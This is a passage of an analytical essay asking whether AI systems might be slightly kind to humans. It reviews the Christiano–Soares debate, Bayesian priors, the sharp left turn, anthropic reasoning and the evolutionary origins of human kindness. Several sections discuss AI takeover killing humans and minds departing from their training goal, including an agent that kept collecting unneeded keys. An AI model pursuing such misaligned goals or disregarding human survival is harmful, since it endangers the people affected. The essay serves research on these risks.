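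*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* reprints an exchange with Soares in which Christiano reasons this way. People who regard kindness as a random goal, like wanting to fill the universe with squiggles, would expect far less than a trillionth of preferences to be kind. Christiano replies that one evolved mind has already turned out kind, so kindness evidently isn't that rare. This assumes that humans are a representative sample, which they may not be if only certain species survive long enough to discuss the question. The argument is also much stronger for evolved minds than for trained ones. One reader of the exchange raised an estimate for aliens to somewhat above 5 percent but still thought AI systems were unlikely to be kind.

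One case is much less helpful for estimating a rate that could be anywhere between 1 and 99 percent. The estimate then depends heavily on the prior, the probabilities that someone gives to the possible values of θ before seeing the case. A convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Before any observation, it gives the next case a probability of a/(a + b) of being kind. After one kind case, the probability becomes

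(a + 1) / (a + b + 1)

The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The estimated rate starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one success, a result that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace.

The answer a flat prior gives depends on how one describes the question, a problem that *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates with lines drawn across a circle. Suppose that kindness requires two unrelated conditions, and someone has a flat prior about how often each one occurs. Humans are kind, so they must have met both. Given that one case, the probability that the next species meets both is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 percent. If kindness requires ten such conditions, the probability is 1.7 percent. Christiano doesn't accept that the causes of human kindness were all required in this way, and the flat prior can't settle whether they were.

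### Two people who both start at 5 percent

As Christiano understands Yudkowsky's view, aliens might have about a 5 percent chance of being nice and AI systems practically none. Two people could agree on 5 percent for aliens and still draw very different conclusions from the human case:

| | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(0.05, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next species is kind, before any evidence | 5% | 5% |
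| Probability that fewer than 1% of species are kind | 17% | 79% |
| Probability that more than half are kind | about 1 in 500,000 | 3.7% |
| Chance that the next species is kind, after one kind species | 9.5% | 52.5% |

Beta(1, 19) suits someone who thinks kindness depends on local accidents that produce it about one time in twenty. This person is fairly sure of the rate, roughly as if they had already seen twenty species, one of them kind. To them, humans look like a lucky case, and observing humans raises their estimate for the next species only from 5 to 9.5 percent.

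Beta(0.05, 0.95) suits someone who suspects that kindness almost never arises, but has little idea how common it would be if that suspicion were wrong. Finding a kind species would be very surprising if the suspicion were right, but not otherwise. So after seeing one, this person considers nearly every rate about equally likely, and the estimate jumps to 52.5 percent.

An example on Centauri Dreams, a website about deep space exploration, takes this attitude further. Someone has an unknown chemical and a row of flasks of water from the same source. The chemical will presumably dissolve in all of the flasks or in none, so one trial practically settles the matter. Someone who thought minds were like this, and gave "all kind" a 5 percent chance, would be nearly certain after seeing one kind species that the next would be kind too. With Beta(0.0005, 0.0095), which approximates this belief, the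 estimate rises from 5 to 99 percent. But evolution on different planets may be more like a row of flasks that hold different liquids.

All these results follow from one formula. If m is the starting probability and r is the correlation between any two cases, the probability after one success is

m + r(1 − m)

For a Beta prior, r is 1/(a + b + 1), which is about 0.05 for Beta(1, 19) and 0.5 for Beta(0.05, 0.95). This r measures how much someone can learn about one species from another, whereas ρ concerned members of the same species. It also depends on what the person knows about the true rate. Someone who is unsure of that rate should expect different species to turn out alike, because if it is higher than expected, all of them are more likely to be kind.

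If Anyone Builds It's *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* argues that evolution and gradient descent are both very unpredictable, and that even rerunning evolution on primates might not reliably produce kindness again. If a rerun from the same ancestors could easily come out differently, humans are poor evidence about species with different ancestors. But unpredictability alone isn't enough to be confident that kindness is rare. An untested coin may be unpredictable on each toss and still be heavily weighted towards heads, and seeing one head makes that more likely. We learn little from humans only if we are unsure whether any given species will turn out kind but fairly sure how often species do overall.

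### Christiano's replies and Soares's answers

Christiano makes much the same complaint, without the mathematics. He writes that he has no idea how Yudkowsky arrives at a distribution narrow enough to support confident predictions. When someone objects that kindness should be rare to begin with and that one case can't do much to change that, he replies that this expectation is itself a poorly grounded guess about the tendencies of minds and genomes, which he trusts less than even a single observation.

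He thinks the guess is poorly grounded because the amounts of kindness he has in mind are too small for selection to remove. Population genetics supports him. Chance matters more than selection when a trait's effect on fitness is smaller than roughly 1/(2N), where N is the size of the breeding population. Geneticists often put the long-run figure for human ancestors at about 10,000, which makes the threshold 1 in 20,000. If giving away a millionth of one's resources lowers fitness by about a millionth, the effect is fifty times smaller than the threshold. This explains how slight kindness could persist, but selection would also fail to remove slight cruelty or a slight fondness for squiggles.

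Soares gives reasons for his guess in *Niceness is unnatural*. He argues that kindness solved problems for human ancestors that could have been solved in many other ways, and that the version humans ended up with depended on details of their environment and their brains. If he is right, a low starting probability makes sense. To justify a narrow spread as well, he needs some idea of how often different details would have led to kindness, and we can't learn that from humans.

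Christiano's other reply concerns the number of chances that each mind has to be kind. Human preferences are a jumble, and he reasons that the more unrelated parts a mind's preferences have, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind. If a mind has 100 independent preferences, each with a 1 percent chance of being kind, the probability that at least one is kind is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent

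If all 100 preferences are perfectly correlated, the chance that at least one is kind is only 1 percent. An AI with varied and inconsistent preferences would therefore be more likely to have a little kindness than one with a single goal.

By the same calculation, a mind also has more chances to be cruel. In the exchange under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of a preference for protecting the weak would not also have a trillionth of a preference for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano answered that he was only disputing the claim that an AI would be too indifferent to spare humans, and that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. His argument is therefore evidence against complete indifference, but not evidence that humans would like how an AI treated them.

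Soares summarized Christiano's position and asked whether the summary was fair. In Soares's summary, someone who has seen one mind turn out kind might start with "a 50%-or-so chance" that it will happen again. Pointing to peculiarities of human development could lower this to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent. Christiano himself had said that such considerations could bring the chance of kindness in AI systems to around 50 percent or somewhat lower, but that "~0% seems like a joke". He separately estimated a chance of about 50 percent that an AI takeover would kill billions.

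Soares's main answer is that humans don't count as a success. He doubts that they satisfy weaker creatures' preferences in the sense Christiano needs, so he finds every argument from having "seen it arise once" suspect. A similar point came from another commenter, who loathed factory farming and would give up a large fraction of their own resources to end it, but felt no regret at the thought of a future without chickens. The commenter concluded that Christiano's single example was less benevolent than Christiano thought.

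Doubt about whether humans are kind in the relevant sense weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. Suppose someone starts from Beta(0.05, 0.95) and thinks there is an even chance that humans are kind. If they are, the estimate for the next species is 52.5 percent, and if they aren't, it is 2.5 percent. The average is 27.5 percent, still more than five times the starting figure of 5 percent. For someone who starts from Beta(1, 19), the same doubt leaves the estimate at about 7 percent, and the answer would hardly depend on whether Soares is right about humans.

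### The charge of drawing the target afterwards

Christiano himself noted that opponents might accuse him of acting like the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Every evolved species might assume that its own quirks are common, and all of them might be wrong.

Imagine 1,000 species, each with a form of art that no other species has. Members of each species ask whether other minds will care about their art. The only case each species can observe is its own, and it does care about its art. Yet only 1 in 1,000 species has any particular art. A species' own case is worthless as evidence, because the species chose which art to ask about by looking at itself.

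Christiano accepts that arguing from human art to art-loving AI would make this mistake. He thinks kindness is different, because any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind or kill them. If 50 of the 1,000 species are kind and all 1,000 ask this question, 950 will look at themselves and find that they are unkind. What a species finds is therefore evidence, because it could have found the opposite.

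Soares accepts that the argument might work for a simple form of caring, such as granting all of a weaker creature's wishes within a budget. He is much more sceptical that it works for doing right by the creature in an intuitively reasonable way, because he thinks that what seems reasonable depends on many human peculiarities. If each of the 1,000 species had its own idea of doing right by the weak and called it "kindness", they would all report a success again.

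A participant in the discussion suggested that doing right by someone can mean doing what that person would mean by the phrase. This makes the idea simpler, because the stronger party takes the details from the weaker one instead of supplying them. But the stronger party still has to decide whose views count and what to do when the weaker one changes its mind, and Soares expects the human peculiarities to affect these decisions.

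The human case also partly shaped Christiano's definition. He says he wants to talk about caring for whatever weak creatures happen to exist because he thinks this is fairly common among humans. If humans cared only about weak creatures that could speak, he might have defined kindness that way. His threshold is easier to defend, because predicting whether humanity would survive requires knowing whether an AI would give up the tiny share of resources that sparing humanity might take, and that share does not depend on how much humans spend on fish. The reply to the sharpshooter charge therefore works well for the question of whether a stronger species leaves a weaker one alive, but poorly for finer questions about how well it treats the survivors.

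### Pessimists and the same single case

Pessimists infer from evolution that a mind won't inherit the criterion that shaped it. That inference also rests on one case, which Yudkowsky himself calls "the only case we know about". If one case can't show much about how often minds turn out kind, the same is true of how often they depart from their training criterion.

The two conclusions are compatible. Someone who used the flat prior for both would give the next mind a 2/3 chance of not pursuing its criterion and a 2/3 chance of being kind.

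Pessimists could still defend a difference if AI training shares the causes of humans' departure from fitness but lacks the causes of their kindness. Pope argues that the departure had a cause specific to evolution. No ancestral human had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could care about it, and natural selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. People tend to value things they can easily form a concept of, such as food and other people. An AI trained on a great deal of human writing can form a concept of what its makers want, so this obstacle needn't apply to it, though having the concept doesn't guarantee that the AI will care about what they want.

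Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* treats another pessimistic lesson the same way. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly grow much faster than training had been improving them, as human abilities came to grow much faster than natural selection had been improving them. Pope thinks the human version happened for reasons specific to evolution. He consistently gives human evolution little weight as evidence, whichever side it seems to support.

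Others dispute what the human case is an example of. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that saying evolution "optimized humans for fitness" is a misleading shorthand, because selection favoured particular traits and fitness only measures how strongly it did so. On this view, the test is whether traits such as a liking for sweet food or for children have lasted. People still have both in cities that look nothing like the ancestral environment, which the essay takes as weak evidence that what an optimization process instils in a mind tends to last.

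Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* and counts humans as one of evolution's great successes. He proposes to score a species by how many copies of its genes exist. By that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. He thinks it matters little that individual people use contraception, because the species has flourished. A real failure, in his view, would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. He grants that nobody would be here to notice if humans had failed in this way, so he looks for other species that did, and finds no ruins of dinosaur or elephant cities.

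A commenter objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not a large total number of genes. Such genes can ruin a species. Suppose that carriers of a gene always leave 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but that each increase of ten percentage points in the gene's frequency reduces every member's offspring by 2 percent of the normal number. Carriers keep their advantage, so the gene spreads to everyone. By then, each generation is 1.05 × 0.80, or 84 percent, as large as the one before, and after ten more generations about a sixth of the population is left. Cannell's score has collapsed, even though selection favoured the gene throughout.

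Cannell replied that selection also acts on whole organisms and groups, which limits such genes, and that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure. The commenter answered that most selection happens among genes within a species. The commenter also objected, in effect, that anyone can take an extreme result of a search, declare that it was the goal all along, and conclude that nothing went wrong. The objection has some force, since the human population was already very large when Cannell chose population as the measure of success. But Cannell counts a species as a failure if it dies out because its new intelligence undermines reproduction, and a critic could have proposed that test before humans existed.

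Soares and Cannell are also measuring different things, since Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* is about what people want and Cannell is concerned with what happened to the species. Both can be right, because a population can grow enormously even if hardly any of its members want it to. Cannell's score is only partly comforting for anyone worried about AI, because human numbers grew while people's tastes still led them to have many children, and birth rates have since fallen in most countries where contraception is easy to get.

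Pessimists have evidence beyond the human case that a mind can depart from the criterion it was optimized for. The agent that kept collecting keys it no longer needed is a machine example, and researchers can repeat such experiments as often as they like. Optimists also need cases besides humans if they want equally good evidence about kindness.

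## Correcting for what observers and survivors can see

Humans can ask whether they are typical only because their species evolved intelligence, built a civilization and survived. If kind species are more likely to get that far, kindness will be more common among species that ask the question than among intelligent species in general. Christiano's reply to the sharpshooter charge doesn't cover this possibility, because the charge was about how the question was chosen, not whether anyone would exist to ask it.

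An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because people can observe a fact only where observers exist. Survivorship bias is closely related, and arises when the cases that died out are missing from the record. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) imagines a man, David, who seeks out ten people who have reached 100 on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that is hardly evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because David would have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people at random, and all ten had lived to 100 on the diet, it would look very good. The ten life stories could be identical in both versions, which would then differ only in how David found the people.

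### Why every civilization finds that intelligence evolved

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably do the same before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) replied that this argument works only if intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, which the existence of humans doesn't show. They compare a scenario in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one in which it requires so much luck that it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. In both scenarios, every civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

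Observer selection doesn't bias the evidence from traits that nobody needs in order to ask questions, such as echolocation. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 percent or on 100 percent of the planets with observers like us. Finding that bats on Earth have it makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* argues that it is sensible to conclude from bats that sonar isn't ridiculously hard to evolve, but suspect to conclude the same about intelligence from humans.

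A record that contains only successes also hides how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Three of the locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the successful attempts, all three take about equally long, because anyone who spent much longer on one ran out of time. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as the others. If becoming kind was a hugely improbable step on the way to civilization, we could not tell from how long it took.

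The timing of human evolution is evidence about how many improbable steps it involved. Suppose a civilization requires n steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet's whole habitable period. Among planets that complete them all in time, the fraction that finish within the first fraction x of the period is about x^n. Humans appeared after roughly 80 percent of Earth's habitable period, with about a billion years to go. With seven steps, only 21 percent of successful planets would have finished this early, and with twenty steps, only about 1 percent. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one such step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. This inference covers only steps that a civilization requires, and it does not rule out a series of ordinary coincidences.

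### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The existence of humans may or may not be evidence about how often such creatures arise, depending on an unsettled question in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the question with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into any other room. A woman who knows all this discovers that her room is one of the first ten, and wonders how the coin landed.

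One answer uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that people should reason as if they were a random member of some set of actual observers, called the reference class. Before the woman sees her room number, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since in both cases everyone in the reference class is in her position. She then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent of people are if it landed tails. The odds for heads therefore become 100 to 1, a probability of 100/101.

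Other people add the self-indication assumption, or SIA, the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. They multiply the ordinary probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it whose situation is indistinguishable from their own. Before the woman sees her room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails puts 100 times as many people in her position. The room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, so she ends at even odds.

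Shulman's slides make SIA more intuitive with a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random telephone number if it lands heads or 100 if it lands tails. Someone whose phone rings has good reason to suspect tails. People who accept SIA treat existing as something like getting the call, while those who reject it deny that anyone was a candidate for existence before being born.

SIA makes the scenario in which intelligence evolves easily about 10^1000 times as likely as the one in which it almost never does. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts SIA and has independent evidence of a trillion trillion to one for the hard scenario should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. SIA would also turn any nonzero chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us into a certainty. Philosophers call this the problem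 of the presumptuous philosopher, after someone who draws sweeping conclusions about the universe without observing it.

The result under SSA depends on the choice of reference class, but SSA doesn't determine who belongs to the class. If it includes only people who have already found that they are in the first ten rooms, the woman's discovery is no evidence, and she stays at even odds. Under SIA the choice doesn't matter, because a larger class makes it more likely that she exists and less likely, by the same factor, that she is this particular member.

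Astronomers run into the same disagreement. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) considers whether expanding civilizations could already have filled most of the universe. Under SSA, one can reply that humans live in the part that is still empty, even if that part is only 0.1 percent of the universe. Under SIA, one has to consider other ways the universe might have been, and humans would have been unlikely to arise in a universe where civilizations hardly ever do.

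### From intelligence to kindness

Shulman and Bostrom's paper is about intelligence, so applying it to kindness takes a further inference. A species must be intelligent to ask how minds turn out, but kindness is not required and can at most make a species more likely to reach the stage of asking.

Civilizations plausibly arise only among creatures that can cooperate, because building telescopes, universities or computers requires large numbers of strangers to trade, keep agreements and teach each other what they know. *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions, so evolved aliens may well keep some marks of that competition. But aliens who have built a civilization are not a random sample of evolved creatures, because they must have met the conditions for cooperation.

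However, cooperation within a group is different from kindness to powerless outsiders. A merchant who cheats a partner loses future business, and a soldier who deserts puts comrades at risk, so a group whose members treat each other well has an advantage. The same group loses little by mistreating creatures who can't trade, fight back or tell anyone. The Roman state, for example, built roads and aqueducts that lasted for centuries while it worked slaves to death in its silver mines.

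Some of the competition on the way to civilization may even favour cruelty to outsiders. According to *the convergent path to the stars*, a series of contests and bottlenecks, including factors that destroy civilizations, narrows the values of whoever ends up shaping a space-faring civilization. The contests are between species, then regions, countries and companies, and the essay assumes that in several of them the powerful exploit the weak. The survivors would be good at working together and at pushing others aside. The essay argues only that these values are more constrained than people tend to think, not that aliens would share human morals, and it doesn't review the arguments against its claim.

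A filter for cooperation also favours kindness to the extent that the two usually occur together. In humans they partly do. *Human Values Are Contingent* describes friendship, romantic love and family love as having blurred into a general goodwill. If such blurring is common, cooperative species will often be kind to outsiders too. But creatures that tracked exactly who had helped whom could cooperate well without any goodwill towards the helpless.

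### The filter in numbers

Suppose there are 1,000 intelligent species, and either 10 percent or 90 percent of them are kind. If humans were a random pick from the 1,000, their kindness would be nine times as likely under the 90 percent hypothesis, so it would favour that hypothesis by 9 to 1.

Suppose there is also a filter, in which a kind species has a 20 percent chance of building a civilization whose members ask such questions and an unkind species has a 1 percent chance. Kind species are then 20 times as likely to produce observers.

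| | If 10% of species are kind | If 90% of species are kind |
|---|---|---|
| Kind species | 100 | 900 |
| Unkind species | 900 | 100 |
| Kind species that produce observers | 20 | 180 |
| Unkind species that produce observers | 9 | 1 |
| Share of observing species that are kind | 20/29 = 69% | 180/181 = 99.4% |

Someone who uses SSA, with observing species as the reference class, compares the figures in the bottom row. A random observing species is likely to be kind on either hypothesis, so finding that humans are kind favours the 90 percent hypothesis by only 99.4 to 69, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would now give that hypothesis a probability of 59 percent, compared with 90 percent without the filter.

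SIA also takes into account the number of observing species, which is 181 under the 90 percent hypothesis and 29 under the other. The existence of observers, kind or not, therefore favours the 90 percent hypothesis by about 6.2 to 1. Multiplying 6.2 by 1.44 restores the ratio of 9 to 1. Comparing the 180 kind observing species under the 90 percent hypothesis with the 20 under the other gives the same ratio directly.

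The result under SSA depends heavily on the factor of 20, which is only an illustration. If θ is the share of intelligent species that are kind, and kind ones are k times as likely to produce observers, the share of observing species that are kind is

kθ / (kθ + 1 − θ)

For the two hypotheses above, dividing one share by the other gives odds of 9(k + 9)/(9k + 1).

| How many times as likely kind species are to produce observers (k) | Odds for the 90% hypothesis under SSA | Its probability, starting from 50% |
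|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| 100 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |

Under SIA the odds are 9 to 1 in every row, as long as a kind species is equally likely to produce observers on both hypotheses. In the top row, the filter works against kindness, as it might if ruthless species usually displaced gentle ones before the gentle ones could build anything. Humans would then have turned out kind despite the filter, and their kindness would be stronger evidence than if there were no filter.

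A strong filter for cooperation can be a weak one for kindness. Suppose that cooperative species are 20 times as likely as uncooperative ones to produce observers, and that 90 percent of kind species and half of unkind ones are cooperative. The average kind species is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1, or 18.1, times as likely to produce observers as an uncooperative species, and the average unkind species is 10.5 times as likely. The factor for kindness is 18.1/10.5, or about 1.7, and SSA gives odds of about 5.8 to 1. If only 10 percent of unkind species are cooperative, the factor rises to 6.2 and the odds fall to 2.4 to 1. The factor could be as high as 20 only if cooperation and kindness to outsiders were almost the same trait, which human history gives good reason to doubt.

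The filter also does little to support the view that kindness is astronomically rare. Without it, the human case favors a rate of 50 percent over a rate of one in a trillion by 500 billion to 1. With k at 20, SSA reduces this to about 48 billion to 1. Reducing it to 2 to 1 would require a k of about a trillion, which means that unkind species would almost never produce observers. If kindness were strictly necessary for a civilization, as intelligence is, then under SSA human kindness would be no evidence about how common kindness is. Unless the filter is that strong, Christiano's argument against vanishingly small rates survives the correction, at least for evolved minds.

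### Who belongs in the reference class

The figure of 1.4 to 1 comes from a reference class that contains only observing species. The class could instead include every intelligent species, even those, like the Neanderthals, that never built a civilization. Of its 1,000 members, 180 would then be kind species that produce observers under the 90 percent hypothesis, compared with 20 under the 10 percent hypothesis. SSA would give 9 to 1, the same as SIA.

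Counting individuals changes the answer again, because civilizations can feed far more people than bands of hunters can. If an observing species has 1,000 times as many members as one that never builds a civilization, members of observing species make up 97 to 99.5 percent of all individuals, and the odds fall back to about 1.5 to 1.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to remove this dependence. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and grew up in a jail cell without learning how many people live in any country. To reason about the populations of Wales and the United States, she should multiply two probabilities. The first is the probability that somebody with exactly her memories exists, which rises with the number of Welsh people. The second is the probability of picking her from everyone in the reference class, which falls as the class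 grows. The product is proportional to the share of the class that is Welsh. If she initially thought every share equally likely, her probability that Wales has more people than the United States rises from 1/2 to 3/4, though actual population figures would be much better evidence.

Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. A question about all intelligent species then needs a class that includes the species that failed, which gives 9 to 1 if each species counts once. Their method differs from SIA when the total number of species is uncertain. If the 10 percent hypothesis came with ten times as many species, it would have 200 kind civilizations, compared with 180 under the other hypothesis. SIA would then slightly favour the 10 percent hypothesis, while their method would still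 give 9 to 1 against it. They support their claim about reference classes with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory for later work. Because the rules remain in dispute, a careful judge would work out the answer under more than one.

The correction also depends on which population one wants to know about. After learning that humans are kind, the person who started at even odds and used SSA with the factor of 20 should give another randomly chosen intelligent species a 57 percent chance of being kind. But this person should give another civilization an 87 percent chance, because any civilization has passed through the same filter. The higher figure therefore applies to aliens who might one day send a signal. It does not carry over to AI systems, which do not have to evolve cooperation and build a civilization before anyone can observe them, although developers do apply a different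 filter when they discard badly behaved models.

### What survival so far says about human temperament

Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, but for nearly all of that time nobody could have killed everyone. Our survival through those years is evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but not about human restraint. The evidence about restraint begins in 1945 at the earliest, with nuclear weapons.

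Suppose the yearly chance of self-destruction has been constant for the past 81 years. The probability of surviving that long is 92 percent if the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, 44 percent if it is 1 percent, and less than 2 percent if it is 5 percent. At face value, survival is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 5 percent, but it is only about twice as likely at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, a species would more likely than not destroy itself within 70 years.

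Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people should not take records of this kind at face value. They are mainly concerned with natural disasters, such as supervolcanic eruptions. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50 percent chance of an eruption in a given period, and the inhabitants survive only one eruption in ten. Eruptions occur on 500 planets, and 50 of those still have inhabitants afterwards. Including the 500 planets without an eruption, there are 550 where somebody is left to study the record. Of these, 50, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption, so the true chance of 1/2 is 5.5 times the frequency the survivors find.

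This factor grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record is unreliable for estimating the chance of an event that would certainly kill everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of disasters that observers could not find in their recent past. They see a possible sign of it in Earth's known impact craters, which include only one that is both very large and recent, the 65-million-year-old Chicxulub crater in Mexico. But we would also expect this pattern if giant impacts were rare.

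Tegmark and Bostrom had raised the same worry earlier, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), about cosmic disasters that could sterilize a whole region of space. They argued that nearly four billion years of life on Earth does not show that such disasters are rare, and looked for evidence that survival would not distort. If the disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because a disaster would stop later planets from forming. Earth formed about nine billion years after the big bang, late enough to suggest that these disasters are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart.

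### The case against the anthropic shadow

Thomas accepts the figure of 1 in 11 but thinks Ćirković and colleagues draw the wrong lesson from it, because they leave out part of the evidence. Suppose life on a planet has lasted eleven periods and its inhabitants find traces of exactly one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11.

If they take their survival for granted, the single eruption favours 1/2 by about 3.9 to 1, because survivors tend to be those who had unusually few eruptions. But their survival is also evidence, because life is about 280 times as likely to last eleven periods if the chance is 1/11 as if it is 1/2. Combining the two gives odds of about 72 to 1 for 1/11. Someone who tossed a biased coin eleven times and saw one head would reach exactly the same odds about the chance of heads. The frequency that survivors observe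 is therefore a good guide to the true rate if the record is long enough.

Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, in which a doctor trusts a negative test result and forgets how common the disease was among similar patients before testing. The same criticism applies to Tegmark and Bostrom, who used Earth's late formation as evidence but not the absence of such a disaster in 13.7 billion years. Including that absence raises their lower limit for the typical interval between disasters from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years.

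Thomas argues that survivors can treat their own survival as evidence, even though they could not have observed anything else. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Jill could have watched life on Earth die out, so for her its survival is clearly evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack can know everything Jill knows about Earth's history. His only extra information is that he is Jack, which is equally likely whatever the eruption rate, so he should reach the same conclusion as Jill.

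*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay, also rejected the effect, though its author was extremely uncertain about it. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the effect and concludes that if humanity has survived by luck, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and surprisingly small human actions could set it off. Turchin still thinks that the shadow shortens the estimated future of life on Earth by only a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which leaves millions of years.

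The filter example has the same structure as this dispute. The number of observing species favoured the 90 percent hypothesis by 6.2 to 1, but SSA gave only 1.4 to 1 because it assumes that observers exist. Thomas's reasoning would count the evidence that SSA leaves out. If Jill watched one particular species on Earth from the start, she would find it nine times as likely on the 90 percent hypothesis that this species turned out kind and built a civilization.

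Jill is like the version of David who chooses his ten people while they are young. Her example is convincing about eruptions because she and Jack want to know the rate on the same planet. It is less decisive about kindness across many planets, because Jill would have to explain why she was watching this planet rather than one of the hundreds where intelligence never led to a civilization. If she chose Earth because it had a civilization, her sample is selected in the same way as a sample of centenarians. Thomas acknowledges that a full analysis depends on contested choices about when people should match their confidence to known chances.

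### Survival without kindness

Even if Thomas is right and survival counts fully as evidence, it is stronger evidence about the risk of self-destruction than about kindness. In Ćirković and colleagues' own model, the more disasters observers find in their past, the less probable it is that such disasters are usually fatal. The same reasoning applies to crises between nuclear powers. If ten crises could each have killed everyone, surviving them all would be about 360 times as likely with leaders who drew back 90 percent of the time as with leaders who drew back half the time.

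Leaders may draw back because they care about people on the other side or because they expect retaliation. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to conquer the rest of the world. That is better evidence of restraint, but the American arsenal was small for most of that time and the United States had already destroyed two cities.

The record also doesn't show what rare individuals would do. If 1 percent of people would press a button that killed everyone, and 500 people chosen at random had each had one, the chance that none of them would have pressed it is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. But nobody has ever had such a button. Presidents and generals need other people to carry out their orders, and even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Human survival is therefore compatible with a small but dangerous share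 of people who would kill everyone if they could.

Some species now asking these questions may not last much longer. Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He calls this a wild guess and says he has little argument for it beyond a general sense of how hard the problem is. He also suspects that a fair number of such species are smarter or better coordinated than humans at the same stage, and that a species with a hive mind, for example, would not need to rush.

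If the guess were correct, it would hardly change the inference from human kindness. Species that fail in this way survive long enough to build an advanced AI, so they can wonder beforehand whether it will be kind, and they count as observers. Even if they had all vanished earlier and all been unkind, removing a third of species would multiply the kind share by at most 1.5. The accidents Soares has in mind also depend more on engineering and coordination than on temperament, so a species of altruists could make the same mistake.

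## Asking whether the causes of human kindness were unusual

Humans are only one example of a species that turned out kind, so they are weak evidence about how often others do, but the causes of human kindness may be better evidence. Humans are probably typical evolved minds in this respect if their kindness came from things that happen to almost any social animal as it evolves, and probably atypical if it took a series of accidents.

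People who think humans were a special case point to six conditions. Human ancestors lived among relatives. They depended on favours and on their reputations, and their groups competed with other groups. They understood one another by using their own minds as a model. They were not very intelligent while selection was shaping their feelings. Much later, some human cultures taught that outsiders matter too.

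### Darwin's hive-bees

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The passage caused some outrage. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for treating the brutality of bees as moral, and *The Times* condemned his theory for undermining the social order. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely want a milder way to limit the population, an early version of the idea that intelligence makes a species gentler. Darwin answered that humans had often limited their own numbers by killing infant girls.

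Darwin expected other intelligent social animals to have a conscience. He argued that an urge such as hunger passes quickly and is hard to recall afterwards, whereas the social instincts are always present. An animal that had abandoned a companion in order to eat would later remember it with dissatisfaction, once it was intelligent enough to keep thinking about the past. Language would then let the community say how its members ought to act, and habit would strengthen their obedience. But such a conscience enforces whatever instincts the species has, so a bee whose instinct was to kill her brother would feel guilty about sparing him. Darwin also believed that animals feel sympathy only for members of their own community. His theory is therefore a reason to expect a sense of duty in other intelligent social species, but not one that extends to outsiders.

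### Kin selection

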